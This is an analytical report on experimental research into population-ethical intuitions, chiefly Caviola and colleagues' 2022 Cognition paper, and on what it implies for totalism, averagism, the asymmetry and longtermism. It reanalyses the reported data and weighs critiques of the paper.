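# Population-ethical intuitions: the experimental evidence and its bearing on longtermism

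## The questions of population ethics and how the 2022 study tested them

Population ethics is the study of how to evaluate outcomes that differ in who exists, how many people exist and how well they live. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, open with an example. A world holds 2.5 billion people, of whom 1.5 billion lead unhappy lives and 1 billion lead happy ones. Forty years later it holds 5 billion people, 2 billion unhappy and 3 billion happy. Setting everything else aside, has the world improved? (The figures roughly match the numbers of people in and out of extreme poverty in 1950 and 1990, though poverty and unhappiness are of course different things.)

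Classical utilitarianism weighs happiness and suffering equally. If each happy person counts as +1 and each unhappy person as −1, the total rises from −0.5 billion to +1 billion, so the world has become better. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks populations only by how much suffering they contain. Half a billion more people now suffer, so on this view the world has become worse, and no number of extra happy people could change that.

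A single number, the suffering weight *w*, describes the range of views between these two positions. It is the number of units of happiness needed to balance one equally intense unit of suffering. Classical utilitarianism sets *w* at 1, and strict negative utilitarianism is roughly the limit as *w* grows indefinitely. If *H* people are happy and *S* people are equally intensely unhappy, the population's value is *H* − *wS*. In the example this value changes by 2 − 0.5*w* billion, so anyone whose *w* is below 4 would judge that the world has improved. They may still judge it worse than no world at all. At *w* = 2, for example, its value rises from −2 billion to −1 billion, which is still negative. Caviola and colleagues found that people on average give suffering more weight than happiness, so the intermediate values of *w* matter.

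### Totals and averages

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better or worse. The two simplest axiologies for populations are totalism and averagism, and Hilary Greaves gives their standard definitions in *Population axiology* (2017). Totalism ranks a population higher the greater its total welfare, which is the number of people times their average welfare. Averagism ranks populations by average welfare alone. Totalism needs a meaningful zero point, usually the level at which a life becomes worth living, to determine whether an extra person adds to the total or subtracts from it.

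The opening example is an improvement on both views, since the average also rises, from −0.2 to +0.2. The views conflict when a population grows while its average falls, and each then has implications that most people would rather not accept. The examples below use a welfare scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

- **The Repugnant Conclusion** (a problem for totalism): 10 billion people at +100 have a total of 1,000 billion, and 1,001 billion people at +1 have a total of 1,001 billion, so the vast population of lives barely worth living is better.
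- **The Sadistic Conclusion** (a problem for averagism): given 1,000 people at +100, adding ten people at −100 lowers the average to about 98, while adding 1,000 people at +10 lowers it to 55, so adding the ten tormented people is better.

The Repugnant Conclusion comes from Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set the terms for the modern debate. Parfit's original wording, quoted in Ryberg's *Repugnant Conclusion* (2019), describes a starting population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. Averagism also has a simpler defect, which appears even when everyone is suffering. If ten people each have a welfare of −100, adding an eleventh at −90 raises the average, so averagism counts adding this suffering person as an improvement.

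Theorists have tried to find a middle ground between totalism and averagism. In variable value theories, each additional life counts for less as the population grows. One version multiplies average welfare by a function of population size that rises and then levels off towards a ceiling, so it behaves like totalism for small populations and averagism for very large ones. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because the total value of lives at +1 can never exceed the ceiling, but it still implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Critical-level theories subtract a constant from each life's welfare before summing. If the constant is 10, a new person at +5 makes the world worse by 5. A low constant brings back something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, while a high one implies that adding enough people with decent lives is worse than adding a few people in agony.

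Greaves attributes this to a series of impossibility theorems, which show that no axiology can satisfy certain sets of conditions, even though each condition is plausible on its own. Choosing a theory therefore means choosing which intuition to give up. That seems methodologically awkward for a field that mostly relies on philosophers' own intuitions, and it is a decent reason to find out which intuitions other people have.

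### Making people happy and making happy people

Totalism implies that adding a person with a good life makes the world better, and many philosophers find this hard to accept. Jan Narveson, who first made the point in 1967, wrote in 1973, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." John Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a person with a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome thinks people rely heavily on this intuition in practice. For example, economists who estimate the value of safer roads count the people saved but almost never the descendants they will go on to have, who will greatly outnumber them.

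Broome shares the intuition but rejects it, at least as a claim about goodness. "Neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good". If adding a woman at +20 and adding her at +60 were each as good as adding nobody, the two additions would be equally good, and they plainly aren't. A defender of the intuition can reply that worlds with different populations are sometimes incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

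This reply creates a new difficulty. If a woman at +20 is added to a world with a man at +80, neutrality implies that the new world is not worse. If the man then drops to +60 and the woman rises to +60, most people would call that an improvement, so the final world is not worse than the original. But the only differences from the original are that the man has lost 20 points and a supposedly neutral person has been added, and a harm plus something neutral should add up to a harm. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out unrelated harms. On this view, even the deaths caused by global warming might not make it bad, because warming will also change how many people are ever born. Broome concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare, though the intuition may survive as a claim about what people are responsible for.

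Hardly anyone is neutral about adding miserable lives. The asymmetry is the view that adding an unhappy person is bad while adding a happy person is neutral. Jefferson McMahan (1981) named this view in *Problems of Population Theory* and thought it matched common sense, but pointed out how hard it is to derive both halves from one principle. Narveson held that coming into existence can neither benefit nor harm anyone. That would explain why there is no duty to create a happy child, but it would also remove the obvious reason against creating a miserable one.

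Suppose that in the opening example the original 2.5 billion lives stay as they were, and half a billion unhappy people and 2 billion happy people are added. Under the asymmetry, this makes the world worse, because the happy newcomers don't count in its favor.

### Longtermism

*Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press, treats longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. According to Elliott Thornley's *Summary*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a strong form, in which effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. The longtermist case for preventing extinction depends heavily on whether future lives count. Greaves and Ord observe that humanity's continuation is extremely important, other things equal, if total welfare matters, but close to a matter of indifference if average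 welfare does. Even for a totalist, the case depends on expecting the future to contain more good than bad, and the higher *w* is, the happier the future has to be to meet that condition.

### The nine experiments

The 2022 paper was published in the journal *Cognition*. Lucius Caviola (then at Harvard) and Geoffrey Goodwin (University of Pennsylvania) wrote it with Andreas Mogensen and David Althaus. Caviola and Goodwin worked in psychology departments. Mogensen was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Althaus was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent large-scale future suffering. That center and Effective Altruism Funds paid for the research.

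| Study | What participants judged | Recruited | Analyzed | Preregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Share of happiness a world or a life needs to be worth having | 529 | 474 | Yes |
| 1b | The same for worlds, with mild or extreme feelings | 431 | 356 | Yes |
| 1c | The same for worlds and lives, with equally intense feelings | 283 | 278 | Yes |
| 2a | Adding one person to a world of a million neutral people | 162 | 157 | No |
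| 2b | Adding one person to an empty world or one of 10 billion | 402 | 369 | No |
| 3a | Populations with equal averages and different sizes | 868 | 789 | Yes |
| 3b | Populations with equal totals and different averages | 866 | 825 | Yes |
| 3c | A better average against a better total | 622 | 461 | Yes |
| 3d | The same people with or without a less extreme second group | 613 | 482 | Yes |
| All | | 4,776 | 4,191 | 7 of 9 |

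All participants came from the United States. Caviola and colleagues recruited them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, except in Study 2b, which used the research platform Prolific. On both platforms, they screened for people with a record of approved work, and they paid participants between 35 and 45 cents. The responses are therefore quick answers from practiced American survey-takers, most of whom had presumably never thought about the question before.

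Six of the experiments (all but 1a, 1c and 3a) showed participants an explicit happiness scale. At −100 a person experiences the worst suffering imaginable, at 0 they feel neither good nor bad, and at +100 they experience the best bliss imaginable. The scale makes it possible to ask precise questions, but participants can misread it. In Study 3c, 159 of the 622 recruits (about a quarter) gave the wrong answer when asked how someone at level 0 would feel, and 96 of those thought that such a person would be extremely unhappy. This error matters because totalism needs the zero point. The researchers excluded the 159 from the main analysis and found the same pattern of results with everyone included. That is reassuring about that experiment, but it remains unclear what people have in mind when they rate a population at +50.

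Seven experiments (all but 1a and 1b) also required participants to accept stipulations. In Study 1c they had to grant that the happiness and suffering described were equally intense. In 3a to 3c they had to grant that the imagined civilizations had several Earth-like planets and no trouble with resources or overpopulation, since otherwise a preference for a small population might just reflect a worry about crowding. In 3d they had to grant that zero on the scale marks the line between lives worth living and lives not worth living. The researchers excluded anyone who refused. This mostly removed few people, but in Study 3d, 67 participants rejected the claim that lives below zero are not worth living. Rejecting it is a substantive and quite common moral position, so the final sample leans towards people who are comfortable with the framework.

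Participants judged whether a world was better existing than not, or which of two populations was better or preferable, but not whether anyone ought to bring about these outcomes. Their judgments concern axiology, the value of outcomes, rather than the ethics of action. The two can differ. For example, most people think five deaths are worse than one, but many of them still refuse to push one person off a footbridge to save five. Caviola and colleagues mention preliminary studies in which participants demanded a higher ratio of happiness to suffering when they had to push a button to create a population than when they only evaluated it. Differences in wording may explain part of that gap.

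The distinction matters especially for the asymmetry. McMahan originally stated it as a claim about moral reasons. He said that the fact that a life would be miserable is a strong reason not to create it, while the fact that a life would be worth living gives no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create it. The 2022 paper tests a claim about whether the resulting world is better or worse. Someone could consistently rate a world with one more happy person as better and think that no one has a duty to have children.

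Although the paper's title uses the word "intuition", most of the experiments record what people say they believe. Only Studies 3c and 3d compare gut reactions with considered answers, by instructing some participants to respond fast and others to think hard.

The researchers preregistered seven of the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance, which limits the scope for fitting explanations to the data afterwards. They did not preregister Studies 2a and 2b, the only experiments that directly test neutrality and the asymmetry, and they set those two sample sizes by rough approximation instead of formally calculating statistical power. The paper's evidence on both views therefore comes from its least constrained experiments.

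The sample size in the abstract doesn't match the paper's method sections. The abstract gives 5,776 participants, and Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2024) repeated that figure when the Global Priorities Institute listed *Population ethical intuitions* as a working paper. The totals in the table above, added up for this report from the paper's nine method sections, are 4,776 people recruited and 4,191 analyzed. In the preprint of *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2021) reported 4,374 participants before Study 2b existed, and adding that study's 402 also gives 4,776. The difference of exactly 1,000 looks like a mistyped digit. It doesn't affect the results, because each experiment's statistics are based on its own sample.

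## How people weigh suffering against happiness

In Study 1a, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy or extremely unhappy. The happy people constantly have experiences like falling in love, and the unhappy people constantly have experiences like being tortured. Participants then said what percentage of people would have to be happy for this world to be "overall positive rather than negative", meaning that its existence would be better than its nonexistence. The average answer was 75.6%. Another group imagined a world in which everyone is extremely happy some of the time and extremely unhappy the rest, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. Their average answer was 75.0%.

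These shares imply a weight, *w*, that people give to suffering relative to equally intense happiness. If a share *p* of the population is happy and the rest are unhappy with equal intensity, the population's value per person is *p* − *w*(1 − *p*). This is zero at the break-even point, so *w* = *p*/(1 − *p*). An answer of 75.6% gives a *w* of about 3.1.

The formula holds only if the two experiences are equally intense, but being tortured is presumably more intense than falling in love. If it is *k* times as intense, then *p*/(1 − *p*) equals *k* times *w*. Someone who weighs equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally but thinks torture is three times as intense will give the same answer as someone who thinks the intensities are equal but cares three times as much about suffering.

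In Study 1c, the researchers tried to remove this ambiguity. They made both feelings mild, assuming that people can more easily imagine equal intensities that way, and told participants that the two were exactly equally intense. In the world they described, anyone who had an hour of one and then an hour of the other would consider the whole experience neutral, and slightly more of the positive feeling would make it better than nothing. The required share fell to 61.8% for people and 60.4% for time, which gives *w* values of about 1.6 and 1.5. Afterwards, 83% of participants said they had assumed equal intensity. The rest split almost evenly over which feeling was stronger, and excluding them didn't change the results.

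So part of the asymmetry seems to be a moral judgment, not just a belief that suffering is more intense. Contestabile (2022), in *Is There a Predominance of Suffering?*, instead reads the asymmetry as a measure of how suffering feels, because the answers about people closely matched the answers about time. But they also matched in Study 1c, where participants had accepted that happiness and suffering were equally intense.

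The answers on time are still odd, because participants accepted that a person who is happy 55% of the time would consider the whole experience better than nothing, yet on average they didn't count such a life as positive. Caviola and colleagues point out that this isn't a contradiction, since a strict negative utilitarian would reject even a life that is 95% happy, whatever the person living it thought. But that is a demanding view to ascribe to people answering a short survey. Some of them may have accepted the stipulation and still pictured suffering as the stronger feeling.

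### Why the average is not a typical view

The most common answer in Study 1c was 51%, which is the smallest whole percentage above half and the answer a classical utilitarian would give. 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%. By subtraction, the other 63% must have averaged about 67%, which corresponds to a *w* of about 2. The weight of 1.6 therefore combines the answers of a large group who weigh happiness and suffering equally and a larger group who mostly don't.

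The conversion formula adds to the problem because the weight rises steeply as answers approach 100%. An answer of 51% gives a *w* of 1.04, 75% gives 3, 90% gives 9 and 99% gives 99, while no finite weight corresponds to 100%. If half of a sample answered 51% and half answered 73%, the average answer would be 62%, which the formula converts to a weight of 1.6. The individual weights would be about 1.0 and 2.7, averaging 1.9, and nobody in the sample would hold a weight of 1.6. David Reinstein, summarizing two evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, quotes an anonymous evaluator who calls it a statistical fallacy to turn such averages into claims about what "people believe".

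In Study 1a, women required 78.4% happiness and men 72.4%, which correspond to *w* values of about 3.6 and 2.6. The difference was in the same direction in Studies 1b and 1c, but smaller and not statistically significant.

### Varying the intensities

Study 1b can show whether participants were trading off amounts of welfare at all. Caviola and colleagues showed them the scale from −100 to +100 and explained that a person at +1 or −1 feels only slightly better or worse than neutral. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of four combinations of mild or extreme happiness with mild or extreme unhappiness, and asked what share of people would have to be happy.

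Suppose mild happiness or suffering has an intensity of 1 and extreme happiness or suffering has an intensity of 100. Someone who gives equal weight to equal amounts of each needs 100 mildly happy people to offset one person in extreme suffering, so 99% of the population must be happy. In the reverse case, one extremely happy person offsets 100 mildly unhappy people, so only 1% must be happy. The last two columns of the table are calculations for this report and do not appear in the paper.

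| Happy people | Unhappy people | Average answer | Share under equal weighing | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme (+100) | Extreme (−100) | 72% | 50% | 2.6 |
| Mild (+1) | Mild (−1) | 65% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Mild (+1) | Extreme (−100) | 82% | 99% | 0.05 |
| Extreme (+100) | Mild (−1) | 62% | 1% | 162 |

No single weight on suffering relative to happiness comes close to fitting all four average answers. A world with 500 people at +100 and 500 people at −1 has a total welfare of +49,500, but only 50% of its people are happy, which is less than the 62% that participants required on average. A world with 820 people at +1 and 180 people at −100 has a total of about −17,000, yet it is at the break-even point implied by the average answer.

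Participants may have ignored the numbers and judged intensity by the words "mild" and "extreme". If they thought of "extreme" as only 1.7 times as intense as "mild", a *w* of about 2.7 would produce both the 82% and the 62%. The same *w* would predict 73% for the two rows with matched intensities, which is close to participants' answer for extreme feelings but too high for mild ones. The anonymous Unjournal evaluator notes that the researchers never checked whether participants in this study accepted the scale.

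A simpler explanation is that many participants started from the idea that a clear majority of people should be happy, then adjusted far too little for intensity. The adjustments were in the right direction, since participants asked for more happy people when the suffering was extreme and when the happiness was mild. If this explanation is right, 3.1 and 1.6 describe how large a majority people want and should not be used as exchange rates between units of happiness and suffering.

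### Negativity bias

Caviola and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry comes from negativity bias, the tendency of bad events to affect people more than comparable good ones. This bias has a plausible evolutionary explanation, since an animal that fails to avoid a danger may die, while one that misses an opportunity usually gets another. Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman argued in 2001 that the impact of bad events also grows faster with intensity than that of good ones. This predicts a larger asymmetry for extreme feelings than for mild ones, and the averages in Study 1b (72% for extreme, 65% for mild) fit the prediction. The difference was significant in a simple test (p = .004) but not after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = .06), so the support is fairly weak.

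Evidence for a negativity bias in moral judgment is mixed. Caviola and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged someone who had done two very bad things to be immoral, even if that person had done many more very good ones. But they also cite a study of how people divide money, which found the preference for doing good to be as strong as the preference for avoiding harm. In Study 1a, participants who were less willing to relive the worst day of their lives in exchange for reliving the best one required more happiness, as the explanation would predict, but the correlation was only 0.11. Participants' current and general happiness made no difference.

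### Adding one happy or unhappy person

In Study 2a, participants imagined a world of one million people at level 0 and rated how much better or worse adding one person would make it, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). Each participant rated a newcomer at 0, one at +100 and one at −100. In Study 2b, the existing world was either empty or held 10 billion neutral people, and each participant saw either the happy or the unhappy newcomer, followed by a neutral one.

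| Existing world | Unhappy person added | Neutral person added | Happy person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million neutral people (2a) | 3.08 | 4.23 | 5.06 |
| Nobody (2b) | 2.38 | 4.25 | 5.64 |
| 10 billion neutral people (2b) | 3.14 | 4.04 | 4.74 |

The intuition of neutrality and the strict asymmetry both predict a rating of 4 for the happy newcomer, but all three averages were clearly higher. The ratings were more extreme for the empty world, possibly because one newcomer determines the average happiness there but hardly changes it in a full world. In Study 2b, Caviola and colleagues included an answer option for participants who thought the question made no sense or didn't know the answer, and less than 2% chose it.

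The researchers had expected the unhappy newcomer to matter more, but the happy and unhappy ratings were about equally far from 4. The distances were 1.06 and 0.92 points in Study 2a, 1.64 and 1.62 for the empty world, and 0.74 and 0.86 for the full one, and none of these differences was significant. This conflicts with Studies 1a to 1c. Building a population means adding people one at a time, so if each happy person adds as much value as each unhappy person removes, any world with a happy majority should have positive value. If *w* were 3, adding someone at −100 should be three times as bad as adding someone at +100 is good.

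A non-significant difference means that the data are compatible with no difference, not that none exists. To show that two effects are practically equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap they would tolerate and then show that the true gap is smaller. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads reported for Study 2b gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from the happy newcomer counting for about 0.2 points more to the unhappy newcomer counting for about 0.3 points more. The effects themselves are about 1.2 points, so the unhappy person could plausibly count for up to a quarter more, but not three times as much, at least if rating points track value.

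The averages could also be equal because some participants hold the asymmetry while others care more about the happy newcomer, so that their ratings cancel out. Each participant in Study 2a rated both newcomers, so the data could show how many people hold each view, but the published analysis compares averages.

The choice of baseline also matters. Participants rated the addition of a neutral person slightly above 4, as if existence were worth a little. Relative to that rating rather than 4, adding a happy person in Study 2a raises the score by 0.83, and adding an unhappy person lowers it by 1.15. The corresponding figures are 1.39 and 1.87 for the empty world and 0.70 and 0.90 for the full one. In all three cases, unhappiness counts for about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as happiness, close to the 1.5 to 1.6 found in Study 1c.

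Caviola and colleagues controlled statistically for the neutral rating and still found symmetry. But their method adjusts for differences between participants and leaves the baseline at 4, which is why their test results hardly changed. The comparison from the neutral rating was again calculated for this report, without a significance test, and a general tendency to approve of newcomers could produce the same pattern. Still, the conflict between the two sets of studies may be smaller than it looks.

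### Whole populations, changes and the word "positive"

Caviola and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a whole population differently from a change to it. They suggest that people look for an acceptable balance of happiness and suffering when judging a whole world, but consider only whether the new person's life is good or bad when judging an addition to it.

The empty-world condition counts somewhat against this. A world that goes from nobody to one happy person is both a change and a complete population, and the ratings were as symmetrical there as anywhere else. Studies 1a to 1c differ in that happy and unhappy people exist side by side, so one group's happiness has to make up for another's suffering. Participants might find that unfair, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because they were no more lenient when the happiness and suffering fell within the same life.

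Stijn Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, agrees that the results seem contradictory and says that the paper does not address one possible explanation. As Reinstein reports it, the explanation is the wording, since participants only said when a world would be "overall positive". They may weigh happiness and suffering equally but call a world positive only if happiness outweighs suffering by a clear margin. They might then want a similar margin of unhappy people before calling a world negative, and consider worlds between the two margins neither positive nor negative.

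In Study 1c, participants required about 62% of people to be happy before they called a world positive. They may give suffering 1.6 times the weight of happiness, or they may weigh the two equally and want a margin. Asking them what percentage of people must be unhappy for a world to be negative would test this. They should answer about 38% if they give suffering more weight, and about 62% if they want a margin. Reinstein searched for follow-up work on the paper and found none.

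Bruers's objection is a good one, and it would remove the conflict with Studies 2a and 2b entirely. There are a few reasons to doubt that it explains everything:

- The question defined "positive" as better for the world to exist than not to exist, which leaves less room for a margin than the word alone would.
- A fixed margin of welfare doesn't fit Study 1b any better than a fixed weight does. With mild happiness and extreme suffering, participants accepted a world whose average welfare was about −17.
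- Framing effects on moral judgments are usually smaller than this. A meta-analysis by McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments that compared positive and negative wordings, and found an average difference of half a standard deviation. Bruers's explanation needs a gap of nearly two standard deviations between the two versions of Study 1c. An effect of average size would account for only about a quarter of the asymmetry.

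The meta-analysis is only loosely comparable. Most of its experiments describe the same options in two ways, such as lives saved and lives lost, whereas someone who considers a middling world neither positive nor negative isn't making a mistake.

The ratings in Studies 2a and 2b may themselves be biased towards symmetry. Adding one person to 10 billion makes almost no difference to a world, so participants may have picked "slightly better" or "slightly worse" just to record whether that person's life was good or bad. According to Reinstein, Bruers has only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, and expects their views to depend on which other populations they could choose.

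### Having a child and creating a world

The economist Dean Spears had already tested the asymmetry as a claim about moral reasons, which is how McMahan originally stated it. In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (2019), Spears described a couple with two children who are deciding whether to conceive another. Participants classified several facts as an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against it, or irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially happy life, and another was that the child would have an especially unhappy one.

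Of 232 participants, 74.1% considered both facts relevant, and only 12.5% held the strict asymmetry, counting the unhappy life as a reason against but the happy life as irrelevant. In a second survey of 186 people, which used a nine-point scale, the figures were 74.7% and 15.1%. Spears counted individual patterns of answers, so opposite views couldn't cancel out as they can in Studies 2a and 2b. Spears's surveys are therefore better evidence that few people hold the strict asymmetry, although a couple's decision involves much more than the value of one extra life. In a later survey, Spears told some participants that everyone else would be just as well off either way, and their answers didn't change.

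A weaker asymmetry may well remain. Spears told 426 other participants how good the child's life would be, as a number from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the share who saw a reason to have the child by 5.4 percentage points and lowered the share who saw a reason against by 8.6. Spears treats this as only a hint, because nobody knows how participants translate the numbers into welfare. Question order also mattered, with about 80% of participants who saw the unhappy life first counting both facts as reasons, compared with 68% of those who saw the happy life first.

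The asymmetry looks far larger in one of Caviola and colleagues' preliminary studies, which asked about pushing a button to create a world. The main paper gives no figures for this study, but the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports some from the paper's supplementary materials. The 172 participants wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one. For a world with 10 people who generally suffer, the median answer was 1,000 who are generally happy. If the feelings are equally intense, *w* is 100, about 30 times the figure from Study 1a.

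Contestabile attributes the difference to a heightened sense of responsibility, which is probably part of the explanation. Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and ten other people a minute of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and all but one said no number of people feeling pleasure would be enough. But responsibility can't fully explain the difference, because people also give extreme answers about their own lives. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45% said no number of extra happy years would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. In Study 1a, by contrast, the average participant accepted lives that feel like torture a quarter of the time.

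The answer format probably matters too. Participants in the button study could name any number, and 1,000 comes easily to mind. Participants in Study 1a filled in a percentage, where 75% already feels like a large majority, and anyone who wanted 100 happy people for each unhappy one had to write 99%. Researchers could measure how much of the gap comes from the format by asking the button question in percentages and the question about a world's value in numbers of people.

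## How people judge population size and average happiness

In Studies 2a and 2b, participants on average thought that adding one happy person improved a world. Totalism and averagism both predict this, because adding a person at +100 to a neutral world raises both its total and its average happiness. Studies 3a to 3d compare whole populations, which can distinguish the two views.

### More people at the same level of happiness

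In Study 3a, Caviola and colleagues described two civilizations that would last for millions of years and were identical except that one was ten times as large. Some participants read that everyone in both was equally happy, and others read that everyone was equally unhappy. They said which civilization they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). Afterwards, all participants answered the same questions about civilizations of people whose lives were exactly neutral.

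| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy | Happy minus neutral | Neutral minus unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 | 0.47 | 1.61 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 | 0.35 | 1.42 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 | 0.23 | 1.16 |

A strict averagist would answer 4 every time. Across the three sizes, participants instead preferred more happy people and fewer unhappy ones, so they gave at least some weight to totals. But as the numbers grew, their preference for larger happy populations weakened and then reversed, with a slight preference for 1 billion happy people over 10 billion (p = .004). Their preference for smaller unhappy populations grew stronger. Caviola and colleagues call this asymmetric scope sensitivity, meaning that people care more about the size of unhappy populations than of happy ones, and conclude that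 it increases with population size.

The neutral ratings suggest a different reading of that last point. Neutral lives add nothing to total happiness, yet participants preferred 10,000 of them to 1,000, and 1 billion to 10 billion. Between the smallest and largest comparisons, the neutral rating falls by 1.17 points and the happy rating by 1.41, so most of the apparent decline in preference for larger happy populations also occurs with neutral ones.

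The last two columns of the table, which were calculated for this report and are not in the paper, subtract this general attitude to size. After the subtraction, unhappiness affects the ratings much more than happiness does at every size, including the smallest, where the raw ratings look nearly symmetrical. But the difference between the two columns shrinks slightly as size increases, from 1.14 to 0.93. On this reading, the asymmetry is real but doesn't grow with size. It only appears to grow because people generally dislike very large populations, which lowers the ratings of both happy and unhappy huge civilizations.

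This calculation has some obvious limits:

- The neutral ratings pool participants from the happy and unhappy conditions, whose attitudes to size may have differed.
- There is no significance test. The researchers did control for neutral ratings and still found an asymmetry, but they averaged over the three sizes, so their test can't show whether it grows.
- The ratio between the columns does rise, from 3.4 to 5.0, though the happy figures are so small that I wouldn't read much into it.
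- The unhappy ratings were already close to the bottom of the scale, which may have hidden some growth.

Some participants' comments mentioned overcrowding, despite the stipulation against it. When asked for an ideal size, the median participant named 1.5 million for the happy civilization and 100 for the unhappy one. Strangely, the second answer wasn't zero. Caviola and colleagues suggest that participants may have valued humanity's continued existence for its own sake. The instructions also left open whether other humans lived elsewhere, so participants who preferred a small civilization may not have wanted humanity as a whole to be small.

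### Trading the average against the total

Study 3b compared two civilizations with the same total happiness of 240,000, one with 4,000 people at +60 and the other with 6,000 people at +40. A totalist should be indifferent between them. Participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier civilization, with an average rating of about 2.3, where 4 again meant no preference. Those who saw unhappy populations preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60 just as strongly. The results were almost the same when the populations were in the millions or billions.

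The unhappy version is more informative because participants there preferred the larger civilization, which a dislike of big populations can't explain. The two preferences were equally strong, although the researchers had predicted that averages would matter more for suffering than for happiness.

Many participants did not realize the totals were equal. When asked directly, 80% correctly said which civilization had the higher average, but only 47% said the totals were the same. When they had to calculate the total for the 4,000 people, 35% of those in the happy condition and 26% in the unhappy condition got it right. More than a third gave one person's level, 60, as the total. Still, the pattern was the same among participants who answered all of these questions correctly, so poor arithmetic does not fully explain it.

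Views other than averagism can explain each of these results. On a critical-level theory, a constant of 10 makes the happy civilizations worth 200,000 (4,000 × 50) and 180,000 (6,000 × 30), so the smaller one is better. The same theory predicts the wrong choice for the unhappy pair, but someone who thinks that intense suffering is disproportionately bad would choose as participants did. Averagism has the advantage of explaining both results.

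In each comparison in Study 3c, one population had the better total happiness and the other had the better average. Participants compared 1,000 people at +100 with five larger but less happy populations, or 1,000 people at −100 with five larger but less unhappy ones. In the table below, ratings above 4 favor the population with the better total, and ratings below 4 favor the one with the better average. The researchers told half the participants to follow their gut reaction and the other half to think hard.

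| Larger population | Happy, gut | Happy, considered | Unhappy, gut | Unhappy, considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Participants were willing to accept a 10-point drop in average happiness for a population 100 times as large. With a 30-point drop, the average answer was close to indifference. Caviola and colleagues take this to mean that a 70-fold increase in total happiness roughly makes up for the lower average. But these answers had a standard deviation of about 2.1 on a seven-point scale, where evenly spread answers would have a standard deviation of 2. Participants evidently disagreed, and few can have thought the two populations equally good.

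Participants preferred 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 even to a billion people at +50, whose total happiness is 500,000 times as large. The researchers suggest that people require a minimum average level, above 50, and that no increase in population can make up for falling below it. They didn't test a case as extreme as Parfit's vast population of lives barely worth living, but they expect that people would reject it too.

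Size affected the unhappy comparisons more than the happy ones. Increasing the larger population from 100,000 to a billion people at −50 clearly strengthened the preference for the 1,000 people at −100, while the corresponding change for happy populations had a small and mostly nonsignificant effect. This again looks like asymmetric scope sensitivity, but a general dislike of large populations would produce the same pattern, since it would lead participants away from the better total when people are happy and toward it when they are unhappy. Study 3c has no neutral comparison that could separate the two explanations.

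### Adding people who suffer slightly less

The oddest result in the paper comes from Study 3d, which compares two civilizations. The first has 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. The second has the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90, who live so far away that the two groups will never meet. This separation is meant to rule out worries about inequality. The second civilization contains much more suffering, with total happiness of −190,000 compared with −100,000, but its average happiness is higher, at −95 compared with −100.

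On average, participants judged the second civilization to be better. On a scale from 1 (the averagist answer) to 7 (the totalist answer), their mean rating was 3.30 when they answered intuitively and 3.65 after reflection. Both means are fairly close to the midpoint of 4, and the paper doesn't report what share of participants preferred the larger civilization. The preference was much stronger when the extra people were at −10, with mean ratings of 2.27 and 2.46.

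The explanations that compete with averagism in Study 3b don't work here, because nobody's intense suffering is relieved and a critical-level theory counts every extra life below zero as a loss. Such a theory better explains the responses to the happy version. Participants opposed adding 1,000 people at +10 to 1,000 at +100 (2.71 and 3.39) but slightly favored adding them at +90 (4.17 and 4.48). A critical level between +10 and +90 would predict both responses.

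After making these choices, participants in the unhappy condition answered a general question about how good or bad it is for new people with lives not worth living to come into existence if they are less unhappy than the current average. They rated this as bad, averaging 3.31 on a scale where 4 is neither good nor bad. Participants in the happy condition rated the corresponding addition as good (4.85). In the unhappy condition, 35% of participants leaned towards averagism in the concrete choices but gave the totalist answer to the general question, compared with 27% in the happy condition.

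Caviola and colleagues think that the concrete task leads people to judge each civilization as a whole. A world in which everyone is at −100 looks worse than one in which half the people are at −10, and participants may not have thought of the second world as the first one with extra victims. The general question makes the addition explicit. If so, many participants who chose the larger unhappy civilization didn't endorse creating miserable people and hadn't noticed that their answer implied endorsing it.

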